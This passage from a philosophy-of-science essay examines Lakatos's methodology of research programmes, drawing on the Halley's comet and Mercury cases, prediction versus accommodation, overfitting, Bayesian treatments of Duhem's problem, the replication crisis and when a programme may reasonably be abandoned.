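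Zahar changed the definition of novelty because, under the old one, Einstein got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. This looks like the sort of repair that Lakatos condemned in science. Lakatos had proposed judging any theory of scientific method by how much of the best science in history it makes out to be rational, so the Mercury case was an anomaly for his own methodology. By his standards, the change was ad hoc unless it also led to a success elsewhere.

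Lakatos and Zahar claimed such a success for Copernicus. Astronomers had known since antiquity that the planets sometimes seem to reverse direction against the stars. In Copernicus's system this follows from the core claim that the Earth and the planets orbit the Sun, because the Earth periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy, who kept the Earth still, had to add a smaller circle to a planet's path and adjust it to match observations. The old definition gave Copernicus no credit for the reversals because they were already known, but the new one does.

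This is a weak defence, because Lakatos and Zahar already thought Copernicus's system was better when they chose the example. A stronger defence is that the change had a reason apart from Mercury. A patch is suspicious when someone has tailored it to the facts, and the date people learned the facts is only a rough sign of tailoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Lakatos also concludes that the change was an improvement, "ad hoc or not".

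### What Halley predicted

Lakatos's favourite novel prediction was the return of Halley's comet, but the record does not support his account of it. In the radio talk, which the LSE has put online, he said that Edmond Halley observed a short stretch of the comet's path and calculated "to the minute" when it would reappear, and that it came back seventy-two years later, exactly as predicted.

Halley published his forecast in 1705. He had used Newton's theory to work out the paths of two dozen comets, and concluded that those of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one comet that returned about every 76 years. If it came back, he wrote, "impartial posterity" would have to admit that an Englishman had discovered this (quoted by Andrews on the History channel's website). The intervals between appearances were not quite equal, which Halley thought was due to the pull of the planets. He expected the comet's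 close pass by Jupiter in 1681 to delay its next return until the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759.

Halley did not predict the day of the comet's return, let alone the minute. The French astronomer Charles Messier, in *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet* (1765), explained that Halley could not have done so without working out exactly how much Jupiter had affected the comet. The seventy-two-year figure is not the comet's period either. Lakatos may have counted from 1686, the year he gave for the publication of Newton's theory, to 1758.

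Alexis Clairaut, Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute made the more exact forecast in Paris. According to History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley's Comet*, they calculated the relative positions of the Sun, Jupiter and the comet throughout its orbit. In November 1758 Clairaut announced that the comet would take about 618 days longer than on its previous trip and reach perihelion in mid-April 1759. He warned that the small quantities he had neglected might shift the date by a month. Johann Palitzsch, a farmer near Dresden, saw the comet on 25 December 1758, and it reached perihelion on 13 March 1759, about a month before Clairaut's date.

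Any astronomer with the old records could have noticed the pattern in the returns of Halley's comet without Newton's help. Expecting the comet to take as long as it had the last time would have put its perihelion in August 1757. The Dutch astronomer Dirk Klinkenberg prepared for its return by plotting fourteen possible paths, for perihelion dates from June 1757 to May 1758, and all of them were too early. The comet came some nineteen months after August 1757, and Clairaut had used Newton's theory to calculate that delay to within about a month. His forecast was novel by every definition, since nobody knew the date, no rival theory implied it, and he could not have used it in his calculation.

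Lakatos also left out Halley's failures. Halley thought at least two other comets returned at regular intervals, and he got their periods wrong. Anyone who judges a programme by its novel successes should also ask how many predictions its supporters made in all.

### Predictivists and accommodationists

Philosophers argued about whether novelty matters long before Lakatos. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that luck could never explain a successful prediction of something surprising, so any theory that made one had to be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Today, predictivists give novel success extra weight, while accommodationists hold that only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters, regardless of who knew what and when.

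The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in his 1921 work on probability that proposing a theory before seeing the data does not in itself make the theory more credible. The timing can seem to matter because people who propose a theory that early usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason makes the theory more credible.

Colin Howson put a similar point in terms of probabilities. Suppose two theories, *h* and *h*′, are equally probable initially. *h*′ implies some observation *e*. *h* contains an unspecified number, which its supporters set to *a* so that *h* also implies *e*. The combined claim "*h*, and the number is *a*" says more than *h*, so it is less probable than *h*, and therefore less probable than *h*′. Observing *e* raises the probability of both claims by the same factor, because both imply it. *h*′ remains more probable because it was more probable beforehand,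 and having predicted *e* gives it no further advantage.

Some predictivists have argued that a theory gets no support from facts that its author used to build it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such facts could never have refuted the theory, so they cannot count in its favour. Howson gave a counterexample. Someone draws a ticket from an urn many times, putting it back each time, and gets a black one in 30 per cent of the draws. The hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Douglas and Magnus (2013) report in *State of the field* that since the late 1980s predictivists have largely accepted that accommodated evidence gives some support, and claim only that predicted evidence gives more.

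Patrick Maher's coin example suggests why novelty might matter. One person watches 99 tosses, records the apparently random results, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down all hundred results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people now have the same list, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. Yet most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so it is far more likely that this person has some reliable method.

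In Marc Lange's version of the example, the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and we trust both people about equally because anyone can see the pattern. This suggests that a correct prediction matters as a sign of something we cannot see directly, such as a good method or a real pattern. Philosophers call this view weak predictivism, and many accommodationists could accept it. Strong predictivism, which holds that prediction is better in itself, remains controversial.

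A scientist who has to explain an awkward fact may also be tempted to force the theory to fit. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, supporters of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Other chemists could see that this was far-fetched without asking whether the fact or the explanation came first. But Peter Lipton argued that scientists often judge their own theories badly, so knowing that someone shaped a theory to fit a fact can be a useful warning.

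It is less clear that scientists themselves give extra credit for prediction. The historian Stephen Brush argued that physicists gave the bending of starlight no extra weight for having been predicted in advance by Einstein. He thought Dmitri Mendeleev's successful predictions of new elements did help chemists to accept his periodic table, but Worrall and Eric Scerri dispute this.

### The danger of overfitting

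The most precise argument for weak predictivism comes from statistics. Measurements contain random errors, so even a true theory will not fit them perfectly. A theory that fits too well is probably fitting some of the errors, which statisticians call overfitting. A straight line on a graph has two adjustable parameters, its height and its slope. A curve with ten parameters can pass exactly through any ten points, errors included, but it may swing wildly between them and miss the eleventh by a long way.

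In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober applied to this problem a result by the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Let *M* be a model, meaning a family of curves with *k* adjustable parameters, and let *L*(*M*) be the curve in the family that fits the data best. Akaike showed how to estimate how well the model will predict new data of the same kind:

expected predictive accuracy ≈ log Pr(data | *L*(*M*)) − *k*

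The first term, the log-likelihood, measures how probable the data would be if the best-fitting curve were true, and a higher value means a better fit. Adding parameters never worsens the fit, because the larger family of curves contains the smaller one. Subtracting *k* corrects for the improvement that comes only from fitting the errors in the data.

Suppose that a simple model with three parameters has a log-likelihood of −20, and a patched version with nine parameters has one of −16. Subtracting the number of parameters gives the simple model a score of −23 and the patched one a score of −25. The patched model fits the existing data better, but we should expect it to predict worse, because its six extra parameters improved the log-likelihood by only four. Akaike's result therefore favours a patch only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than the number of parameters it adds. A gap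 as small as two could still be misleading, since the scores are only estimates.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, used this result to explain when prediction matters. They imagined two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers after seeing all of it. If they arrive at the same theory, or if we can calculate a score for each theory, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. But if we do not know what the theories say or how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober suggested that accommodation is a bad method only when a scientist does nothing to guard against overfitting.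 They did not say how often real scientists are in Annie's position.

They also thought the argument could apply beyond curves, with a theory's assumptions about what exists taking the place of parameters. An undiscovered planet would then add several parameters, for its mass and orbit. Le Verrier needed about as many parameters for Neptune as for Vulcan, so he could hardly have told which planet was real by counting them. Astronomers found out by looking for the planets, which gave them data he had not used. It is even harder to say what would count as a parameter in a programme like Bohr's.

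Counting parameters also fails if a scientist searches through too many hypotheses. Someone who tries thousands of three-parameter models and keeps the best has far more freedom to fit the data than three parameters alone would give. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a study that compared many aspects of infants' upbringing, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to turn up by chance.

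### A Bayesian account

Mortera and Thompson's 2025 account of novel success uses Bayesian reasoning, in which we revise the probability of a hypothesis by comparing how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Their main example is based on a murder case in California. A police officer sees a man running from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer, and the man has the victim's blood on his clothes. He says that he was only a witness and that the killer was a huge Samoan. About one per cent of the local population are Pacific Islanders. A DNA test on a stain from the scene finds a profile about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than if it came from someone of another ethnic group.

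With the probabilities that Mortera and Thompson chose, the man is 36 per cent likely to be guilty if he did not know about the DNA result when he described the killer, and over 90 per cent likely if he did. They assumed that a guilty man would have a 5 per cent chance of blaming a Samoan if he did not know the result, and would be certain to do so if he did. His knowing the result therefore makes the odds of guilt twenty times as high, raising them from 36:64 to about 92:8.

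Mortera and Thompson conclude that it does not matter in itself whether evidence is old or new. In one version of the story the DNA result comes after the man's statement, and in the other it comes before. The order matters because it changes how probable the statement would be if he were lying. The blood on his clothes is just as probable whenever his lawyer thinks of a defence.

The exact percentages depend on guesses by the authors, who invite readers to try others. The comparison with science is also imperfect, because testimony is only as reliable as the witness, while other scientists can check for themselves what follows from a theory. Knowing the order of events is therefore most useful to people who cannot examine how a scientist built a theory. White, a defender of strong predictivism, replies that even experts with all the evidence cannot be sure how reliable their own methods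 are, so they can still learn something from a successful prediction.

Bayesian reasoning once seemed unable to give a theory any credit for explaining known facts. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that if scientists are already certain of some evidence *E*, its probability is 1. Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a theory *T* given *E* is P(*T*) × P(*E* | *T*) / P(*E*). If P(*E*) is 1, P(*E* | *T*) is also 1, so the evidence leaves the probability of *T* unchanged. Mercury's orbit would then have given Einstein's theory no support. Mortera and Thompson answer that we should ask how probable the advance in Mercury's orbit would be under each theory if we had not already observed it. It is almost certain under Einstein's theory and improbable under Newton's. They cite a 1992 calculation by William Jefferys and James Berger that puts the odds at about 30 to 1 in Einstein's favour.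 This approach requires scientists to judge what they would have expected if they had not known a familiar fact, and they may reasonably disagree about that.

### When accommodation is as good as prediction

Accommodated evidence can be as good as predicted evidence when scientists already have good reason to trust the general model and need the data only to fill in a number. In Howson's example, draws from an urn support the estimate based on them for this reason. Mayo's example is a teacher who calculates a class's average test score from the students' scores. The average is bound to fit the scores, but they are also the best possible evidence for it.

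A theory can gain as much support as it would from a novel prediction by explaining a known fact without any adjustment, as general relativity did with Mercury's orbit, or through a patch that improves the fit by enough to outweigh the added complexity. Lakatos's 1970 definition was therefore too strict. A programme that explains many known facts with few new assumptions may be doing well even if it predicts nothing that scientists don't already know. A programme that needs a new assumption for every fact has the fault that worried Lakatos.

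Accommodation is sometimes better evidence than prediction, because scientists who know what a theory predicts may unintentionally slant their observations towards it. Mayo discusses the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which produced two results in favour of Einstein's prediction and a third that seemed to contradict it. The astronomers discarded the third because they thought the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate, but Robert Hudson argues that there were good reasons to question their explanation. The measurements of the advance of Mercury's perihelion avoid this problem, because Le Verrier and Newcomb made them decades before Einstein proposed his theory.

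## How much should repeated failure lower confidence in a theory?

When a prediction fails, scientists cannot work out by logic alone which assumption to blame, but they still have to decide how far to trust the theory. Many philosophers represent a person's confidence in a claim as a probability, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). They call this number a degree of belief and ask how an experiment should change it.

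The sums are easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A degree of belief of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true) / (chance of the result if the claim is false)

Suppose someone gives a theory odds of 9 to 1, and an experiment then produces a result that is twice as probable if the theory is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 4.5 to 1, which lowers their degree of belief from 0.9 to about 0.82. If the result is equally improbable either way, the odds don't change, so even a result that surprises the theory's supporters may give them no reason to doubt it.

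### The Moon's acceleration

Eighteenth-century astronomers knew that the Moon seemed to be slowly speeding up. In 1787 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace appeared to explain this with Newton's theory, and astronomers counted it as a triumph. In 1853 John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected calculation accounted for only about half of the effect, so the same observations now contradicted the theory, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment.

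In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling argued that astronomers had been rational to keep Newton's theory when the Moon's motion did not match its predictions, and he extended the argument in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The core here is Newton's theory, and the auxiliary hypothesis is that neither tidal friction nor anything else noticeably changes the speed of the Earth's rotation. Astronomers were using that rotation as their clock, so if it were slowing down, the Moon would seem to speed up.

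Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer of the time would have given the core a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, and would have thought that neither affected the other. The observed acceleration was impossible if both were true. If the auxiliary was false, Dorling put the chance of an effect of the right size and direction at 0.05, since an unknown disturbance could have produced almost anything. If only the core was false, he put it at 0.001. Multiplying each starting belief by the chance of the result gives:

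| Core | Auxiliary | Belief beforehand | Chance of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. The core is true only in the first two rows, so its new probability is 0.018/0.02006, or 0.897. The auxiliary is true only in the first and third, so its new probability is 0.00006/0.02006, or 0.003. Belief in Newton's theory hardly changes, and nearly all the loss of confidence falls on the auxiliary. If Laplace's calculation had been right, so that the result was certain when both assumptions were true, belief in the core would have risen from 0.90 to 0.996 on the same figures. Astronomers could therefore reasonably treat the success as strong support for the theory and the failure as a minor problem.

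Dorling found that the core holds up even when it starts out less probable than the auxiliary. With starting probabilities of 0.6 for the core and 0.9 for the auxiliary, the core falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.067. This result depends heavily on the 0.001 probability he gave to the observed acceleration if the core is false and the auxiliary true. He reached that figure by estimating that only about a fiftieth of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by how seriously astronomers took them, would make the Moon speed up by roughly the right amount. Most rivals implied no lasting acceleration, and those in which gravity takes time to travel tended to imply far too much.

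If the rivals had predicted the acceleration outright, so that its probability was 1 if the core was false, the same starting beliefs would have left the core with a probability of only 0.15. Dorling thought Marx's theory was in this position. Many rival theories led economists to expect workers' living standards to rise, so the rise counted heavily against Marx's.

A failed prediction can raise confidence in a theory. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. The measured effect differed from the predicted one by a factor of two, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would explain the difference. Physicists still took the experiment as strong support, because without such currents there was no reason to expect an effect of anything like that size. Relativistic quantum mechanics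 later accounted for the factor of two.

### Where the numbers come from

Dorling's calculation can be run in reverse, a weakness that Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, considers fatal. A scientist who assigns prior probabilities of 0.9 to the auxiliary and 0.6 to the core, and thinks the result is fifty times more probable if the core is false, will blame the core. Bayes' rule does not settle which scientist is right. Mayo concludes that Dorling has redescribed Duhem's problem as a question about which probabilities are correct.

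One difficulty is that a starting belief of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for every alternative to Newton's theory, including those that nobody had yet thought of. Mayo notes that the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended leaving more room for these. Estimating the chance of the result if Newton's theory is false is a harder problem, because its being false implies nothing definite about the Moon. A scientist has to average over all possible rivals, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon called intractable because "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science" (quoted by Mayo).

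Salmon's solution was to compare two specific theories. The ratio of their probabilities depends only on how probable each was beforehand and how probable each makes the result, so nobody needs to consider the unknown rivals. But we learn only which of the two is better supported, not whether both are poor.

Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, offered a different way round the difficulty in 2001. He separated the blame that a theory deserves simply because the core and the auxiliary cannot both be true from anything else the result may reveal. If *h* is the starting probability of the core and *a* that of the auxiliary, and the two are independent, the first kind of blame reduces the probability of the core to:

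*h* × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *ha*)

Strevens's formula can be used without specifying what the unknown rivals predict. It implies that a failure lowers confidence in the core less if the core was probable to begin with, and more if the auxiliary was. With Dorling's starting beliefs, the core falls to 0.78 and the auxiliary to 0.13. Dorling got 0.897 and 0.003 because he assumed that most of the rivals could not explain the Moon's motion either. The formula is therefore sufficient only when the result has no further bearing on the choice between the core and its rivals, and it still needs starting beliefs.

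Mayo would do without degrees of belief. She thinks scientists should subject the auxiliary to a separate test that it would probably fail if it were false. The evidence about tidal friction was inconclusive, so astronomers were entitled to say that nobody had shown Newton's theory to be at fault. The figure of 0.003 implies that they could also be almost sure the auxiliary was false, which Mayo thinks they were not entitled to be. She points out that in the dispute over the mirror used at the 1919 eclipse, nobody cared how strongly Arthur Eddington, who led the defence of Einstein's prediction, believed in the theory.

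Mayo is right that no one should treat 0.897 as a measurement, but the calculation helps people see why they disagree. If two astronomers blame different assumptions for the Moon's acceleration, they must differ either in their starting beliefs or about how well the rivals explain it. They can investigate the first difference by testing the auxiliary, as Mayo recommends, and the second by working out what the known rivals predict.

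### A series of failures

In a degenerating programme, supporters respond to each failure with a new version of the theory, which then fails too. Suppose that each new version has a 0.5 chance of predicting correctly if the theory's core is true, because its supporters may have chosen the wrong auxiliary hypothesis, and a 0.1 chance if the core is false. The chance of failure is then 0.5 if the core is true and 0.9 if it is false, so each failure multiplies the odds that the core is true by 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. Someone who starts at 9 to 1 goes to 5 to 1 after one failure and to about 2.8 to 1 after two.

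All this assumes that the failures are independent, which they often are not. Several experiments may rely on the same instrument or the same mistaken estimate. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that all the tests share a fault that makes every one of them fail, whether or not the core is true. To keep the overall chances of success at 0.5 and 0.1, the chances without the fault must be 0.625 and 0.125. The table gives the degree of belief in the core when the failures are independent and when the tests may share this fault.

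| Failures so far | Independent failures | Possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

If the failures are independent, a believer becomes a doubter at the fourth. If the tests might share a fault, belief never drops below 0.74 and then starts to recover, because ten failures in a row would be strange even for a false theory, which can sometimes pass a test by luck. By then the probability of a shared fault has risen from 0.2 to 0.90. More tests of the same kind would be useless, so supporters need to check the assumption the tests share or find a test that doesn't rely on it.

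If Vulcan, the supposed planet inside Mercury's orbit, did not exist, every prediction of its transit was bound to fail. The missing transits were therefore strong evidence against Vulcan, but astronomers could not count each one as a separate failure of Newton's theory.

One success multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5, which offsets almost three independent failures. After five failures, a single success would raise belief from 0.32 to 0.70. The number of failures that one success offsets depends on how risky the predictions are. If the chance of success is 0.1 when the core is true but only 0.001 when it is false, ten failures reduce belief only from 0.90 to 0.76, and one success multiplies the odds by a hundred. For predictions of this kind, Lakatos was right that a few "dramatic, unexpected, stunning predictions" could outweigh many anomalies.

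Supporters sometimes excuse failures by saying that success was always unlikely. If they put the chance of success at 0.15 when the core is true and 0.1 when it is false, ten failures leave their belief in the core at 0.84. But a single success would multiply the odds that the core is true by only 1.5, so they could not treat it as a great victory. People who change their estimates after seeing the result can avoid losing confidence whatever happens, which is a good reason to write the estimates down beforehand.

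### The cost of extra assumptions

The chances in the table are made up. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, tries to calculate them from the theories themselves. A theory with an adjustable quantity *θ*, such as the mass of an unseen planet, does not give one probability for the data. It gives a different probability for each value of *θ*. The marginal likelihood is the average of these, weighted by how plausible each value was before anyone saw the data:

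p(data | theory) = ∫ p(data | *θ*, theory) p(*θ* | theory) d*θ*

A theory that fits the data only for a narrow range of *θ* has a low marginal likelihood, because it fits badly for most values and the marginal likelihood averages over them all. This penalises needless complexity, much as Akaike's criterion does by subtracting the number of parameters. Costa calls a programme progressive if changes to its auxiliary hypotheses raise the marginal likelihood, and degenerating if they lower it.

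Costa applies this to Neptune using a model by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. It compares the hypothesis that an unseen planet is disturbing Uranus with the hypothesis that the errors in its predicted position are only noise. The ratio of the two marginal likelihoods is:

*B* = (1 + *λ*)^(−1/2) × exp(½ × *λ*/(1 + *λ*) × *z*²)

Here *z* measures how closely the errors match the pattern that the planet would cause, and *λ* is larger when the planet's effect was less definite beforehand. The first factor penalises vagueness, and the second rewards a good fit. If *λ* is 100 and *z* is 2, *B* is 0.72, so adding the planet makes the theory slightly worse. If *z* is 5, *B* is about 24,000. The formula overstates the support for the planet because it treats the pattern as known in advance, whereas Adams and Le Verrier had to work out the orbit from the errors.

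Costa takes Mercury's unexplained advance to be 43 arcseconds a century, with an uncertainty of 0.5. Vulcan could have caused an advance of any size, which Costa represents by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20. The probability density at 43 is then about 0.002 for Newton's theory with Vulcan and 0.8 for general relativity, a ratio of about 400 in favour of relativity. Costa then treats the failure to find Vulcan as a measurement of zero effect with an uncertainty of 5 arcseconds. This lowers the density for Newton's theory with Vulcan to about 10⁻¹⁸ and raises the ratio to more than 10¹⁷.

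That last figure should not be taken literally, because it comes from the far tail of a bell curve that Costa chose for convenience, and nobody measured how thoroughly the astronomers had searched. Jefferys and Berger made different assumptions and calculated a ratio of about 30. All of these figures favour Einstein, but by very different amounts. Costa's definition of "progressive" also differs from Lakatos's in not requiring novel facts, since a change can raise the marginal likelihood by neatly explaining something old.

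### Research that builds on false results

In some sciences, most failures do not appear in the journals. The best-known evidence comes from psychology. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published attempts to repeat 100 studies, and only 36 per cent gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. A result is usually called significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect. This and similar findings became known as the replication crisis.

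Pollanen (2026) argues in *The Certainty Bound* that honest and careful researchers could have produced such a literature. If psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with studies large enough to detect 35 per cent of real effects, they will find 35 true effects. They will also find 45 false ones, because 5 per cent of the 900 false hypotheses will pass by chance. Only 44 per cent of these 80 discoveries are real. If replicators then detect 75 per cent of the real effects, and 5 per cent of the false ones pass again by chance, about 36 per cent of the replications will succeed. Even if the original studies were so large that they never missed a real effect, at most 69 per cent of the discoveries would be real.

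The agreement with the observed 36 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can observe the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Pollanen chose 10 per cent as a plausible value, and other combinations of values give similar rates. The calculation supports the idea that the crisis could have happened without widespread misconduct, but it does not rule misconduct out.

Pollanen uses the same reasoning to define degeneration. Let Λ be the chance that a test detects a real effect divided by the chance that it reports a false one, which is 0.35/0.05, or 7, in the example. Suppose researchers base each new hypothesis on a published finding. The hypothesis is true with probability *π* if the finding is true, and false otherwise. Pollanen calls *π*Λ the progress ratio. If it is 1 or less, the share of findings that are true falls with each generation, towards zero.

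Pollanen's example is the search for candidate genes, in which researchers picked a gene they suspected of influencing a disease or trait and tested it. With Λ at 7 and *π* at 0.1, the progress ratio is 0.7. If one finding in eight is true initially, the share falls to 8.1 per cent in the next generation, then to 5.4 and 3.7 per cent in the two after that. Geneticists avoided this decline by testing about a million variants at once and accepting only results with a false-positive rate of 5 in 100 million, which raised Λ to about 16 million. Independent replication also helps, because requiring two successes squares Λ.

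A programme below this threshold could look healthy, since its members would keep publishing positive results. However, the model is crude because it holds Λ and *π* constant and assumes that researchers never notice which findings fail. Pollanen accepts that it captures only part of what Lakatos meant, because it leaves out how researchers patch theories after the fact.

### Meehl's rule and ego depletion

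In a 1990 paper, *Appraising and Amending Theories*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl agreed with Lakatos that scientists may defend a theory by changing its auxiliary hypotheses, but held that the theory must first earn this through a record of success in risky tests. He compared such a record to money in the bank, and argued that a theory without one should not get the benefit of the doubt when it fails.

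Bayes' rule explains why the successes have to be risky. Psychologists often predict only that one group will score higher than another. Even if their theory is worthless, the groups will probably differ slightly, and the prediction will have about an even chance of being right. A success can therefore at most double the odds that the theory is true. Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. A random guess along the planets' path round the sky would come that close about once in 180 tries. Newton's theory had plenty of such successes by 1859, and this is a better reason for Dorling's 0.9 than a guess about what astronomers felt. Meehl's rule would have allowed Le Verrier to defend Newton's theory by proposing Vulcan, even though the theory was false. The rule is about which theories deserve a defence, and it cannot guarantee that the defence will succeed.

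Ego depletion is a harder theory to defend. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control uses up a limited resource, so that people who have just resisted a temptation will do worse on the next task that needs willpower. Many experiments seemed to support this. A 2010 review by Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But journals tend to publish positive results, so the review probably missed many failures.

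In 2016 Hagger and colleagues reported a replication of the ego depletion effect by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. They found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the computer task did not properly test the theory. Vohs then led another replication, published in 2021, in which 36 laboratories used two different procedures on 3,531 participants and found an effect of 0.06. The team calculated that the data were four times more probable if there was no effect than if there was an effect of about the size they had expected. Someone who was 90% confident in such an effect before seeing the data should drop to about 69%, and someone who was undecided at 50% should drop to 20%.

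The two replications used different tasks, so the 2016 task cannot explain both failures. The theory also had little credit in Meehl's sense, because most of its many successes were predictions that tired people would do worse, without specifying how much worse. Its defenders could still say that neither study tired people enough, but they need to state in advance what would be enough and then find the effect. Both replications are compatible with an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far smaller than the effect that made the theory famous.

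Repeated failure might seem less worrying for Lakatos's followers, as Rubin (2025) argues in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a "Crisis" in Lakatos' Philosophy*. For Popper, a theory is a universal statement such as "all swans are white", which one black swan contradicts. Lakatos thought scientific theories make causal claims, such as that being a swan causes whiteness. A black swan does not contradict this, because some other cause may have interfered. Psychologists can never rule out other causes, and Meehl, whom Rubin quotes, pointed out that their own colleagues are busy studying them.

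Rubin infers that Lakatosians can treat a failed replication as a reason to look for a hidden moderator, an unnoticed difference between the two studies that changes the effect. Brian Earp and David Trafimow argued in 2015 that repeated failures by different researchers should gradually lower confidence in the original finding. Rubin replies that confidence in the hard core should stay the same however many replications fail. Confidence that the programme is progressive should fall, but only when the auxiliary hypotheses that explain the failures also turn out false.

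This is defensible as advice about what to work on, and it fits Lakatos's view that a programme's merit is separate from its truth. But it conflicts with Bayes' rule if it is meant as advice about what to believe, because a failure that is more probable when the core is false must lower the probability of the core, even if only slightly. The two approaches lead to much the same verdict on ego depletion. Baumeister and Vohs blamed the task for the 2016 result, but the effect still did not appear when Vohs's team tried other tasks. Rubin agrees that this kind of failure should count against a programme.

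## When is it reasonable to give up a research programme?

Repeated failure can lower scientists' confidence in a theory, but their degree of belief alone doesn't determine when they should stop working on it. A physicist who gives a theory a one in ten chance of being true may still spend years on it if success would matter enough. Another may be almost certain of a theory and leave it because it has no interesting problems left. Lakatos pointed out in a footnote that by "rejecting" a programme he meant ceasing to work on it, so he was asking what scientists should do rather than what they should believe.

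### A better rival

Lakatos looked for an objective reason to reject a programme, one that did not depend on scientists' moods or on who held power. His answer was that a better rival must first have overtaken the programme.

One of his examples was the ether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. If the Earth moves through the ether, it should meet an ether wind. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this wind and found at most a small fraction of what they expected. Michelson thought they had refuted Augustin Fresnel's version of the ether theory. But Hendrik Lorentz saved it by supposing that objects change their dimensions as they move through the ether, which would hide the wind. Lorentz admitted that nobody could yet test this. Ten years later Michelson looked for a wind higher above the ground, again found none, and went back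 to Fresnel's theory because its main competitor now seemed improbable.

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, explained without an ether why the Michelson–Morley experiment had detected no ether wind, and it led to many other predictions that experimenters confirmed. Physicists regarded the experiment as decisive evidence against the ether only after these successes, about twenty-five years after it was performed. Lakatos concluded that scientists can recognise a crucial experiment only with hindsight, once a better programme has explained the result.

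A rival's progress also makes the older programme worse by Lakatos's standards. Each new fact that the rival correctly predicts is an anomaly for the older programme, which is degenerating by definition if its supporters can explain the fact only afterwards. They can recover by producing a new version that correctly predicts something else. Lakatos wrote that if they cannot do this "after sustained effort", they have lost.

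Lakatos wanted to protect young programmes, because they usually start behind. His example was the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of molecules. Its rival, which he called the phenomenological theory, described how heat behaves without saying what it consists of. By his account, the kinetic theory lagged for decades and seemed only to reinterpret known facts. It pulled ahead in 1905 with the Einstein–Smoluchowski theory of Brownian motion, which attributes the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid to collisions with molecules.

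This account is oversimplified. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell used the kinetic theory to derive the surprising result that the viscosity of a gas hardly depends on its density, and experiments soon confirmed it. So the theory had at least one novel success long before 1905. But at the end of the century some leading physicists still doubted that molecules existed, and those who kept working on the programme did succeed.

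For a programme with a powerful rival, Lakatos proposed that scientists ask whether it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. If it would, he thought they should protect it for a while. He also saw reason for some people to stay with an old programme after a new one has overtaken it, because they may develop it in unforeseen ways that give the new programme more to explain.

### Giving up with no rival in sight

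A failing programme may have no competitor. In 1983 the philosopher Ian Hacking read Lakatos as holding that nobody should abandon a theory until there is a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a radical position, because it seems to mean that accepting a theory with all the marks of falsehood is better than admitting ignorance. It questions whether Lakatos held this view, citing his attack on Marxism, which he apparently thought people could give up even if no other programme predicted the fate of capitalism. He probably agreed with Popper that nobody can predict the broad course of history, in which case no such programme could succeed.

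Lakatos can be read either way on whether scientists need a better rival before giving up a programme. He said in a radio talk that there is "no refutation without a better theory". Elsewhere he wrote that research foundations should refuse money to degenerating programmes, and did not add that there must be a rival to fund instead.

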